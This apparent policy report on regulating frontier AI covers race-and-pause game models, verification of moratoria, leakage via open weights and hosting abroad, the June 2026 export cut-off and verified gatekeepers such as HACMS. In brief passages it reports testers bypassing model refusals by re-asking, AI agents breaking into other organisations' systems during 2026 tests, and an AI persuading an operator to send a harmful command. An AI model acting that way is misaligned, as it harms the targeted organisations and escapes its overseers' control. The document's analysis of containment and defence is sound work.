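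More recently, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied whether two states would stop racing to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* compares racing with pausing for maximum safety. Based on surveys of experts, they assumed that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with probability 15%. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little doubt about the technology, their formulas give three results.

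- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, both a joint pause and a joint race are stable.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced.

If the states are twice as uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that sprints is less likely to win.

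A state that is far ahead may be willing to pause alone, but one that is far behind keeps racing unless a catastrophe would be about four times as bad as winning would be good. In this model, pausing slows a state down without reducing the value of winning, so it resembles adopting guaranteed systems that eventually match unverified ones. The thresholds would be higher for guaranteed systems that remained permanently less capable.

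Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium easier to agree on. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. This shows that concern has spread, but it's weak evidence that any government now values avoiding a catastrophe more than winning the AI race. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven co-authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

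### Objections to the two-player race

Some economists would reject the claim that fear of catastrophe can turn the race into a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses by this measure, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. But the formula could hardly give any other result, because it has no term for a catastrophe, which is like setting D to zero in the illustration above. The paper's defence is that defeat by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. That is plausible as a description of how governments behave, and it has the same effect as a high discount rate in ARIA's model.

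Experiments suggest players' positions in the race matter too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. A company that develops unsafely may lose everything it has earned, but its accident doesn't hurt the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria of a similar game for companies that always make the same choice. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium if the risk of losing everything is below about 52%, safe development is the only one above about 92%, and both are equilibria in between. In the experiment, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A shared catastrophe would give companies even less reason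 to be careful, because each would bear only part of the harm it risked.

Two-player models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians facing an election may make choices that don't serve their country in the long run. They expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more states, and they note that their game ends when someone wins, although the loser might keep building its own system. They also cite Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who question whether winning would give a decisive advantage. If it wouldn't, a country that raced alone would gain less, and restraint would be easier to sustain.

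Companies inside a country are racing as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common limit on the share of computing they spend on research would stretch it to 69 months. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the extra danger, and adding laboratories makes each of them race harder. In this model, the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. So a government that wanted to keep an agreement with a rival would first have to restrain its own companies, and a national guarantee requirement might help it do that.

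### What verification between states would add

In the illustrative game, the prisoner's dilemma exists because a rival can race alone and take the whole prize. Verification reduces that temptation. Suppose inspectors catch a lone racer in time with probability r, and that the other side then races too, so the two split the prize after all. The lone racer's expected payoff falls to (1 − q)(1 − r/2) − qD, and restraint is stable when

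D > ((1 − q)(1 − r/2) − v/2)/q

With a 10% risk and guaranteed systems that keep a fifth of the prize, the threshold is 8 without inspections. It falls to about 5.8 if inspections catch half of all cheating, and to about 4 if they catch 90%. Perfect inspections would lower it to 3.5, which is also the threshold for restraint to be better for both sides. That would remove the prisoner's dilemma, but inspections can't help in a deadlock, where neither side wants the agreement.

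Inspectors also have to find cheating early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development while one is six months behind. If the one behind secretly carries on, it needs about 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme started after a year of compliance could catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years in 5.7.

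In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1 for an open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. That threshold is surprisingly low, but at that rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that regards a successful breakout as intolerable would want much closer inspection.

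Inspections cost money, and each country will pay for them only up to what it gains from cooperating. As the time available to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and the cost rises. With Gan's numbers, the agreement is no longer worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months, and doubling the cost makes an agreement unsustainable from the start. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. In the model, being overtaken is also a serious loss in itself, even though the original leader still reaches the final stage first in the simulation. The general point that shorter warning times make an agreement harder to sustain doesn't depend on the exact dates.

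It is less certain how much an agreement would lower the danger. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. Reciprocity therefore adds little to a short pause, but it lets the leader pause for longer without being overtaken. A joint two-year pause lowers the risk to 7% only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the laggard keeps developing its own system afterwards, the risk is 79%.

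Proof certificates would help with only part of the inspection, because a valid certificate for one system doesn't rule out an uncertified system running in another building. To check for uncertified systems, inspectors would have to count chips, visit data centres and audit the records of training runs, and Gan notes that nobody has yet established how well these methods would work for AI. The hotline and dialogue that the United States and China announced in September include no such inspections.

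Compliance with an agreement to use only guaranteed systems may be harder to check than compliance with a complete pause. Under a pause, any large training run breaks the rules. If countries are still allowed to use frontier models to write verified software, as Dalrymple's container scheme requires, busy data centres are normal, so inspectors have to find out what the computers are doing.

Openness also carries risks. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can expose a country's military secrets. Inspectors who reveal that two countries are nearly level might also set off the close race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. However, Jensen and colleagues report that in a later model, publishing capabilities reduces the risk, except in intensely competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.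 Inspectors could limit the danger by reporting only whether a country has kept to the agreement, not how capable its systems are.

The competitiveness of guaranteed systems matters more when verification is expensive. Countries that share the income from these systems have more to lose if the agreement collapses, and can spend more on inspections. If this income raised the value of cooperating in Gan's example from 2.5 to 2.8 and changed nothing else, the shortest warning time at which the agreement is worth keeping would fall from 6.9 months to about 3 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would reduce it to about 3.4 months. A country that wants its rivals to accept guarantees therefore has a practical reason to make guaranteed systems profitable and share the proceeds, even if fear of catastrophe brings the two sides to negotiate.

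## Where unverified models would go

Developers could avoid a national guarantee requirement by building or hosting unverified models abroad, publishing the models' weights, staying too small for the rule to apply, or using the models inside the company without releasing them.

| Route | What would have to move | How hard that is |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting abroad | The weights, and customers' requests over the internet | Easy for anyone with spare chips abroad |
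| Development abroad | Chips, electricity, staff and investors | Slow for an American company, but its customers can switch to existing foreign developers |
| Open-weight release | One copy of the weights | Easy, and nobody can undo it |
| Staying below the threshold | Nothing | Gets easier as developers learn to do more with less computing |
| Use inside the company | Nothing | Easy, if the company can earn money from the model's work |

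Model weights are the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in a little over two hours. A developer could then serve its existing customers from another country. Moving training is much harder because it takes a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the United States restricts who may buy them.

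But customers can leave even if no laboratory relocates, because Chinese developers already sell capable models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive says this saves millions.

Companies below the threshold can build strong models. New York's heavier duties start at 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below both thresholds. Epoch's much rougher estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is below New York's. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and, by these estimates, used about an eleventh of the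 computing. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, against 150 for GPT-5.

A training run of that size is also affordable. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 1,800 chips three months. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $8 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot, but many companies could still afford the total.

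A developer can use a model internally without relocating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of OpenAI's own test, so a rule covering only sales would not have stopped them. A company can also sell what the model produces, such as software or a drug candidate, and keep the model to itself. A legislature would have to decide what counts as internal use. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected institutions in about 15 countries before any general release, which is neither private use nor an ordinary sale.

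### How far behind the downloadable models are

Open-weight release is the most worrying route because the developer permanently loses control of the model. How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

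Four months is probably at the low end. The average gap in Epoch's scores is 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, were about eight months behind. Epoch had previously put the average lag at three months, so its estimates don't show open models catching up.

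*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes two kinds of test of cyberattack ability. In the first, models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. In the second, models attacked simulated computer networks, and one of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

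AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that matching those jumps is taking longer. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer model that beat GLM-5.2, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in joint tests by AISI and CAISI. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

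Built-in safeguards don't offset the risk from this capability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped develop attacks without refusing. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing.

### Sale against download

Suppose the best verified product trails the frontier by 12 months and the best open model trails it by four. Anyone can then download an unverified model eight months ahead of anything the rule allows a company to sell. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the downloaded model handles tasks four times as long. The table repeats the calculation for other lags.

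| Lag of verified products | Open models trail by 4 months | Open models trail by 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Level | Open models 4 months behind, with tasks half as long |
| 12 months | Open models 8 months ahead, with tasks 4 times as long | Open models 4 months ahead, with tasks twice as long |
| 24 months | Open models 20 months ahead, with tasks 32 times as long | Open models 16 months ahead, with tasks 16 times as long |

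If verified products trailed by no more than open models do, buyers would have little reason other than price to download an unverified model. The price difference can be large, though. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is roughly a short word), while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50. The first column makes the rule look better than it would be for general-purpose assistants, because nobody has a verified one to sell, even one that lags far behind.

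The law would mostly restrain people who obey it. AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders a few months to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A strict ban on selling unverified models would reverse this advantage. A hospital's security team would use a verified product 12 months behind the frontier, while a criminal would use a downloaded model four months behind. Legislators could exempt defenders, but would then have to decide who qualifies.

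The lag might also change once the rule was in force. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of American ones. If those outputs are an important source of Chinese developers' progress, withdrawing American models from sale would slow open models too. However, open-model companies would gain the customers American developers lost, and could spend the added revenue on bigger training runs. The first effect would help regulators, but they could not safely assume it would outweigh the second.

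### What companies did under earlier rules

The European Union has the most experience of AI companies reacting to strict rules. Several held products back there.

| Product | American launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |

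European rules delayed all three products by between four and eighteen months but didn't drive the companies out. That is weaker evidence about a guarantee requirement than it looks. Google and Meta could satisfy a privacy regulator by changing notices and settings, and the delay ended when they did. A developer of a general-purpose model wouldn't know what to change to meet a guarantee requirement.

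Meta also tried to keep some models out of Europe by contract. Its licence for the 2024 Llama models that process images excludes people and companies based in the EU. But the weights were on the internet, and a licence can't stop people from copying them into the EU.

Research on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has mostly found losses of products and investment, and has found less about companies moving. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied the Google Play store and estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. Some companies did move on paper. In 2018 Facebook changed the terms for about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, whose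 contracts had been with its Irish company, so that the GDPR would not cover them. The change did not require Facebook to move any engineers or servers.

Environmental rules provide better evidence about physical relocation, and the results vary. Rema Hanna estimated that amendments to the US Clean Air Act led the multinationals they covered to increase foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied Europe's carbon market and found no evidence that multinationals shifted emissions to countries outside it. Carbon permits were cheap for much of that period, and governments gave many of them away.

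The clearest case of leakage involves old car batteries. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that the air near American recycling plants became much cleaner, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply, and the health of newborns worsened within two miles of Mexican recycling plants. Used batteries are cheap to ship, and Mexico already had plants to recycle them. AI models are also cheap to move, and other countries already have data centers that can run them. The lead rule at least made Americans safer, whereas an unverified model that moves abroad can still attack computers in the country that banned it.

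### When a strict rule spreads instead

Companies sometimes follow a large market's strict rule everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Microsoft, for instance, extended the main rights in the EU's GDPR to its consumer customers worldwide in 2018, the same year that Facebook moved its users' contracts. Bradford argues that a rule spreads when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the standard is strict, the thing it regulates can't easily leave, and companies find it impractical or expensive to make separate versions.

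Frontier AI meets the first condition in Europe and the United States, but not reliably the last two. A company can serve different models in different countries from the same data centre, so the choice depends on cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has £20 billion in annual sales outside the regulated market, and that running two versions of its model costs £1 billion a year. If selling only the verified version would lose 3% of those sales, or £0.6 billion, the company sells that version everywhere. If it would lose 30%, or £6 billion, the company keeps an unverified version for other markets. The break-even point is a 5% loss of sales.

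A guarantee requirement would therefore spread by itself only where the capability gap is small, as it might be for power-grid controllers. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI law would probably spread this way. Such spread is more plausible for duties such as documentation and risk assessment, which a developer can do once and use in every country.

### The June 2026 cut-off

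In June 2026 the United States restricted access to two frontier models, which showed how quickly a government can act when a company runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a few cyber-defence partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model.

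According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order was aimed at foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone the day the order arrived. A developer that had to tell apart verified and unverified uses, or permitted and forbidden customers, could face the same problem.

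The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which had published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is correct, the restriction kept very little from anyone who wanted to use that technique.

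The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The order produced a stronger safeguard in under three weeks, but it also caused an outage for all the model's users. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

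It is hard to tell how many customers left. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that shares in the company behind GLM rose by more than 30% on the following Monday, after it released GLM-5.2 and advertised that nobody could take its model away. The article also noted that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese, but Chinese models had overtaken American ones there before the order. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, Chinese models had led for 20 consecutive weeks by mid-September, so their lead began around the start of May. In the last of those weeks, they handled 61.2 trillion tokens and American models handled 21.8 trillion.

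Cost explains this better than the June order does, since Chinese open models on the service are 60% to 90% cheaper. OpenRouter's data also leaves out what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its users probably care about price more than most. The figures show that customers can switch in large numbers when they have a reason to, but not what a longer ban would do.

Governments reacted more visibly. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that French politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for European AI that Washington couldn't switch off. Any state-backed models that result will take years to appear, and an American requirement for safety guarantees wouldn't cover them.

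Export controls such as the June order keep American models from foreigners, who then look for substitutes. A guarantee requirement that banned domestic sales of unverified models would lead Americans to look for substitutes too, and they would be the largest group of paying customers that foreign developers have ever had access to.

### Tools against leakage

Governments have four main tools to prevent this.

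**Conditions on market access** apply to anyone who sells in a country, wherever the developer is. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that moved its servers to Singapore would still have to comply to sell lawfully in Europe. These conditions don't work when there is no seller, as with a downloaded model. A legislature could forbid businesses to build unverified models into their products, and inspectors could check for them at a bank or a hospital, but not on a private computer.

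**Licences for large training runs** are required before anything is sold, so they also cover models that a company keeps for itself. But the threshold is hard to set. Most of the open models in Epoch's table that have computing estimates took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss them all. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover them, but on the earlier assumptions a developer could reach it with about 320 chips in three months. Many universities and small companies would then need licences for models that no one considers dangerous. A national licence requirement also doesn't apply abroad, and most of the leading open developers are in China.

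**Duties on cloud providers** would require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities and report large training runs. The Commerce Department proposed this for foreign customers in January 2024. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would bring remote access under export-control law, according to ModernAction's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. These duties could also stop cloud companies from hosting unverified open models. But a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A company that owns such a server could run the model without a cloud provider. Providers would also have to inspect their customers' work to recognise a model that someone had renamed and slightly retrained.

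Export controls can cover chips or models. Chip controls slow foreign developers but also give China a reason to make its own chips. Controls on models are harder to apply, because customers abroad use American models over the internet while the weights stay in the United States. Tech Policy Press notes that open-weight models have so far avoided these restrictions, since nobody can contain a file once it is published. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models doesn't cover open-weight models either.

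| Tool | Abroad | Open weights | Below the threshold | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Closed for lawful sales | Open | Closed only if the rule covers sellers of every size | Open |
| Licences for training runs | Open | Closed for large domestic developers | Open | Closed for large runs |
| Cloud duties | Partly closed, since foreign clouds escape | Partly closed, since private servers escape | Partly closed, if providers report smaller runs | Open to companies with their own data centres |
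| Controls on chips | Slower, but open | Slower, but open | Open | Open |
| Controls on access to models | Open | Open | Open | Closed only for foreign staff |

Market access and training licences work well together, because the first covers foreign sellers and the second covers domestic companies that never sell. Together they would have covered every closed frontier model discussed here whose training run exceeded the limit. They would not have covered GLM-5.2, whose developer is in China and whose users can run it on their own machines. To restrict such models, a government would need the agreement of the countries where developers publish them. Without that agreement, it can only limit what people connect the models to and make the likely targets harder to attack.

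## Requiring guarantees only for high-stakes uses

A legislature could require safety guarantees for frontier models only in uses where a failure would be severe and engineers can model the setting, as they often can for power grids, medical devices, vehicles, industrial control and some critical software. For other uses, developers could rely on tests, audits or safety cases.

This requirement would be much less burdensome. A power grid controller, for example, does one job, so engineers can specify what it must never do. If a gatekeeper checks the frontier model's outputs, engineers don't have to verify the model itself.

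Buyers in these industries already pay for reliability. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, has four levels that limit how often a system may fail dangerously. The third allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of continuous operation, or about 0.0009 a year, which is close to the limit of 0.001 in the earlier grid example. Suppliers also lose less by taking longer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) says getting to market quickly probably matters less in safety-critical industries than in most others.

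Most operators would find it hard to leave a country that adopted the rule. A power company can't move its grid abroad, though a manufacturer can build a new factory in a country without the rule.

### How a gatekeeper works in use

An unverified model proposes an action, and a verified monitor checks it against the world model and the specification. If the action passes, the monitor sends it to the equipment. If it fails or arrives too late, a verified backup takes over.

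The monitor also has to check that the backup could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. If the system starts in a safe state and every approved action passes this check, the system stays safe for as long as the world model remains accurate, however bad the AI model's proposals are.

Suppose an AI decides every few minutes how much insulin a pump delivers. The monitor could reject any dose that might push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low, taking into account a wide range of possible meals and exercise. The backup would have to return to a cautious preset dose and alert the patient rather than leave the pump off, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin.

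Dalrymple and colleagues apply the idea to self-driving cars. Their specification is a ranked set of rules, so avoiding a collision could take priority over staying in lane. The world model covers roads, weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and monitors check during the journey that its assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, the backup takes over with a smaller set of rules, such as stopping without hitting anything. The backup also assumes less about the surroundings, so it can remain safe when the main guarantee no longer applies.

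Engineers can state what the whole car must avoid without formally defining a pedestrian, even if they can't specify what it means for the neural network to recognise objects correctly.

### The proposal for self-driving cars

A 2024 forum post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, describes how to build such a guarantee in layers. The bottom layer is a verified kernel, which rules out certain software faults. Engineers then measure how often the sensors fail. A neural network drives the car, but simpler verified code blocks any action that breaks a formal set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

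Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published RSS in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at its maximum rate, B. The following car accelerates at up to a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 41 metres. The monitor would therefore block a command from the network that would close the gap to 35 metres.

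If the front car could brake no harder than the car behind, the distance would be only 18 metres, so the cautious assumption more than doubles the gap. But 41 metres is still less than the two-second gap that British drivers learn to keep, which is 50 metres at this speed, so in this case caution requires no more space than good human driving.

The layers also make testing easier. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars do no worse. Suppose instead that a proof covers the driving decisions, and the camera and radar must not both miss another car more than once in 100 million miles. If their failures are independent, each can miss up to one car in 10,000 miles, a rate that 30,000 miles without a miss would support. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects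 both sensors, such as heavy snow, they will both miss a car about once in a million miles.

The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. RSS implies that the car won't *cause* an accident if its sensors work, but another driver can still hit it. The post excludes pedestrians who jump into the road and acts of God such as meteor strikes, exceptions its author added after publication. People could also exploit the car's caution to force it off the road, which the author considers a nuisance rather than a safety problem. This definition of safety is reasonable for assigning blame, but a regulator would also want to know how many people die.

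Admittedly, the proposal would require proof for a problem that is already largely solved. Waymo already carries passengers without a human driver in several American cities, and its public case for safety rests mainly on testing and crash records. A law that required a proof could therefore take a useful service off the road. Regulators could avoid this by giving existing operators time to add a verified monitor.

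### What attackers could and couldn't do in HACMS

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) is the best test so far of whether verified software can contain a hostile program in a working machine. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme in three 18-month phases. Its "air team" worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter that can carry two pilots.

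DARPA hired a Red Team of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with all the documents and source code. They connected to the original quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they compromised the helicopter within an hour.

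The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, and proved three things about the result:

- The software has no memory errors of the kind that hackers often exploit.
- The quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

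The Red Team had another six weeks and failed to break in. For a harder test, the researchers used the seL4 kernel to split the communication and navigation computer into two partitions, one for the critical code and the other for Linux and some camera software. The Red Team then received full control of the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera software in flight, but couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

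In February 2017 they attacked the helicopter in flight, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that some subsystems failed but the aircraft stayed safe. According to DARPA, the two test pilots aboard couldn't tell the verified software from the original by how the helicopter flew.

The last phase added a verified geofence, which overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a set area. It is a full gatekeeper because it works whether a hacker or an ordinary bug caused the bad command.

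A Linux partition under hostile control is a fairly good stand-in for an unverified AI. The proofs had important limits, though:

- The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. They also left out radio jamming.
- An authorised user could give any command, including one that crashed the aircraft. An AI that persuaded the operator to send a bad command would therefore pass every check.
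- Some of the software had no proof, including the operating system on the helicopter's flight computer and most of the tool that assembled the final system, as Cofer and colleagues acknowledge.
- There was no proof that the whole system was secure. Klein and colleagues explain that their method works only for properties that the division into components can enforce.
- The seL4 proofs don't rule out leaks through the timing of events. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) also lists the kernel's start-up code as unverified.

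The Red Team found no memory errors or breaches of isolation in the verified components, and concluded that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack". This is a strong security result, but nobody proved that the helicopter would always fly safely. A geofence, for example, doesn't stop a helicopter from flying into a hill inside the fence.

The loss of performance was modest. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, about 10% more than the 206 taken by a comparable unverified kernel. Programs from a verified compiler ran 12% slower than those from an ordinary one at a common setting, and a verified web browser had an overhead of 24%. They attribute such gaps to the extra proof needed for each shortcut in the code, so proofs that take less work should narrow them. Several of the systems also lacked features that their unverified counterparts had.

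### What has reached everyday use

Verified components are already in use. The verified compiler is a commercial product, and seL4 runs in some aerospace systems. DARPA says it has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that participants in a public challenge at the DEF CON conference failed to hack the quadcopter. In a follow-on programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) used a container on seL4 to run unmodified software that coordinates several drones. This is close to what a gatekeeper needs, but the test was a simulation with real hardware in the loop.

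Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, now heads ARIA, whose current work resembles that programme. After moving its applications strand to cybersecurity, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical components they could, and others to attack them. One of its remaining control projects concerns the supply of medicines. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and is now developing tools with industrial partners.

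By late 2026, ARIA had not announced a verified gatekeeper around a frontier model in everyday use. A legislature that required one would be relying on good evidence about the components, from HACMS and similar projects, but very little evidence about the complete system.

### Harm outside the list

A general-purpose model can do great harm even when it isn't used for anything a regulator lists as high-stakes. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 weren't running a grid or a hospital, so a law limited to such uses wouldn't have covered them. Verified software at the targets might have stopped some of the attacks, but a list of critical infrastructure would probably have left out a company that hosts AI models.

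*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests extending the idea of responsible behaviour beyond driving. It is illegal to knowingly help a terrorist make a biological weapon, so a specification could forbid an AI to give such help, and could err heavily on the side of refusing. This avoids simulating the human body, which Andrew Dickson considered hopeless. But whether an answer helps a terrorist depends on who is asking and what they already know. A court can weigh this afterwards, but a monitor would need a formal rule in advance.

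Uses also change over time. A hospital might buy a model to summarise patients' notes, and a year later its doctors might be following the model's advice on doses. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its developer. That works for a deliberate change, but a gradual one may have no obvious date on which those duties begin.

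A regulator could instead apply the requirement to the equipment. If every command to an infusion pump has to pass through a verified monitor, it doesn't matter which model produced the command or what the hospital bought the model for. The monitor wouldn't help if a surgeon acted on the model's advice by hand.

The highest-stakes uses may be inside the developer's own company, where a model can help write its successor, watch for intruders or trade on financial markets. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market.

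A legislature could add some internal work to the list. Testing an agent's ability to attack computers is dangerous but has a fairly narrow safety requirement, which is that nothing leaves the test environment except through a monitored channel. HACMS showed that verified partitions can enforce this kind of requirement against skilled attackers. But developers would have to scale the method from one aircraft computer to a data centre, and some tests are useful only if the agents have internet access. A sandbox also can't make it safe for employees to run the code an agent writes.

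### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would aim frontier AI law mainly at large developers rather than at particular models or uses. Their illustrative rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where a firm's conduct can quickly make a safe product risky.

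Supporters of regulating the whole company argue that dangers such as deception arise mostly during training, and that users can't detect or fix them later. Legislators also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system. Some risks, such as weak protection of secret research methods, don't come from any single model. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could become dangerous in combination with a weaker model that has that knowledge. A law that regulates the whole company can cover all of these risks.

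Ball and Ramakrishnan also think rules about uses can be the most burdensome kind. They examined a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. By their reading, a small business might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media. This is a good objection to broad lists of uses, but it has little force against a rule for grid controllers and insulin pumps, which would cover few companies and equipment that regulators already inspect.

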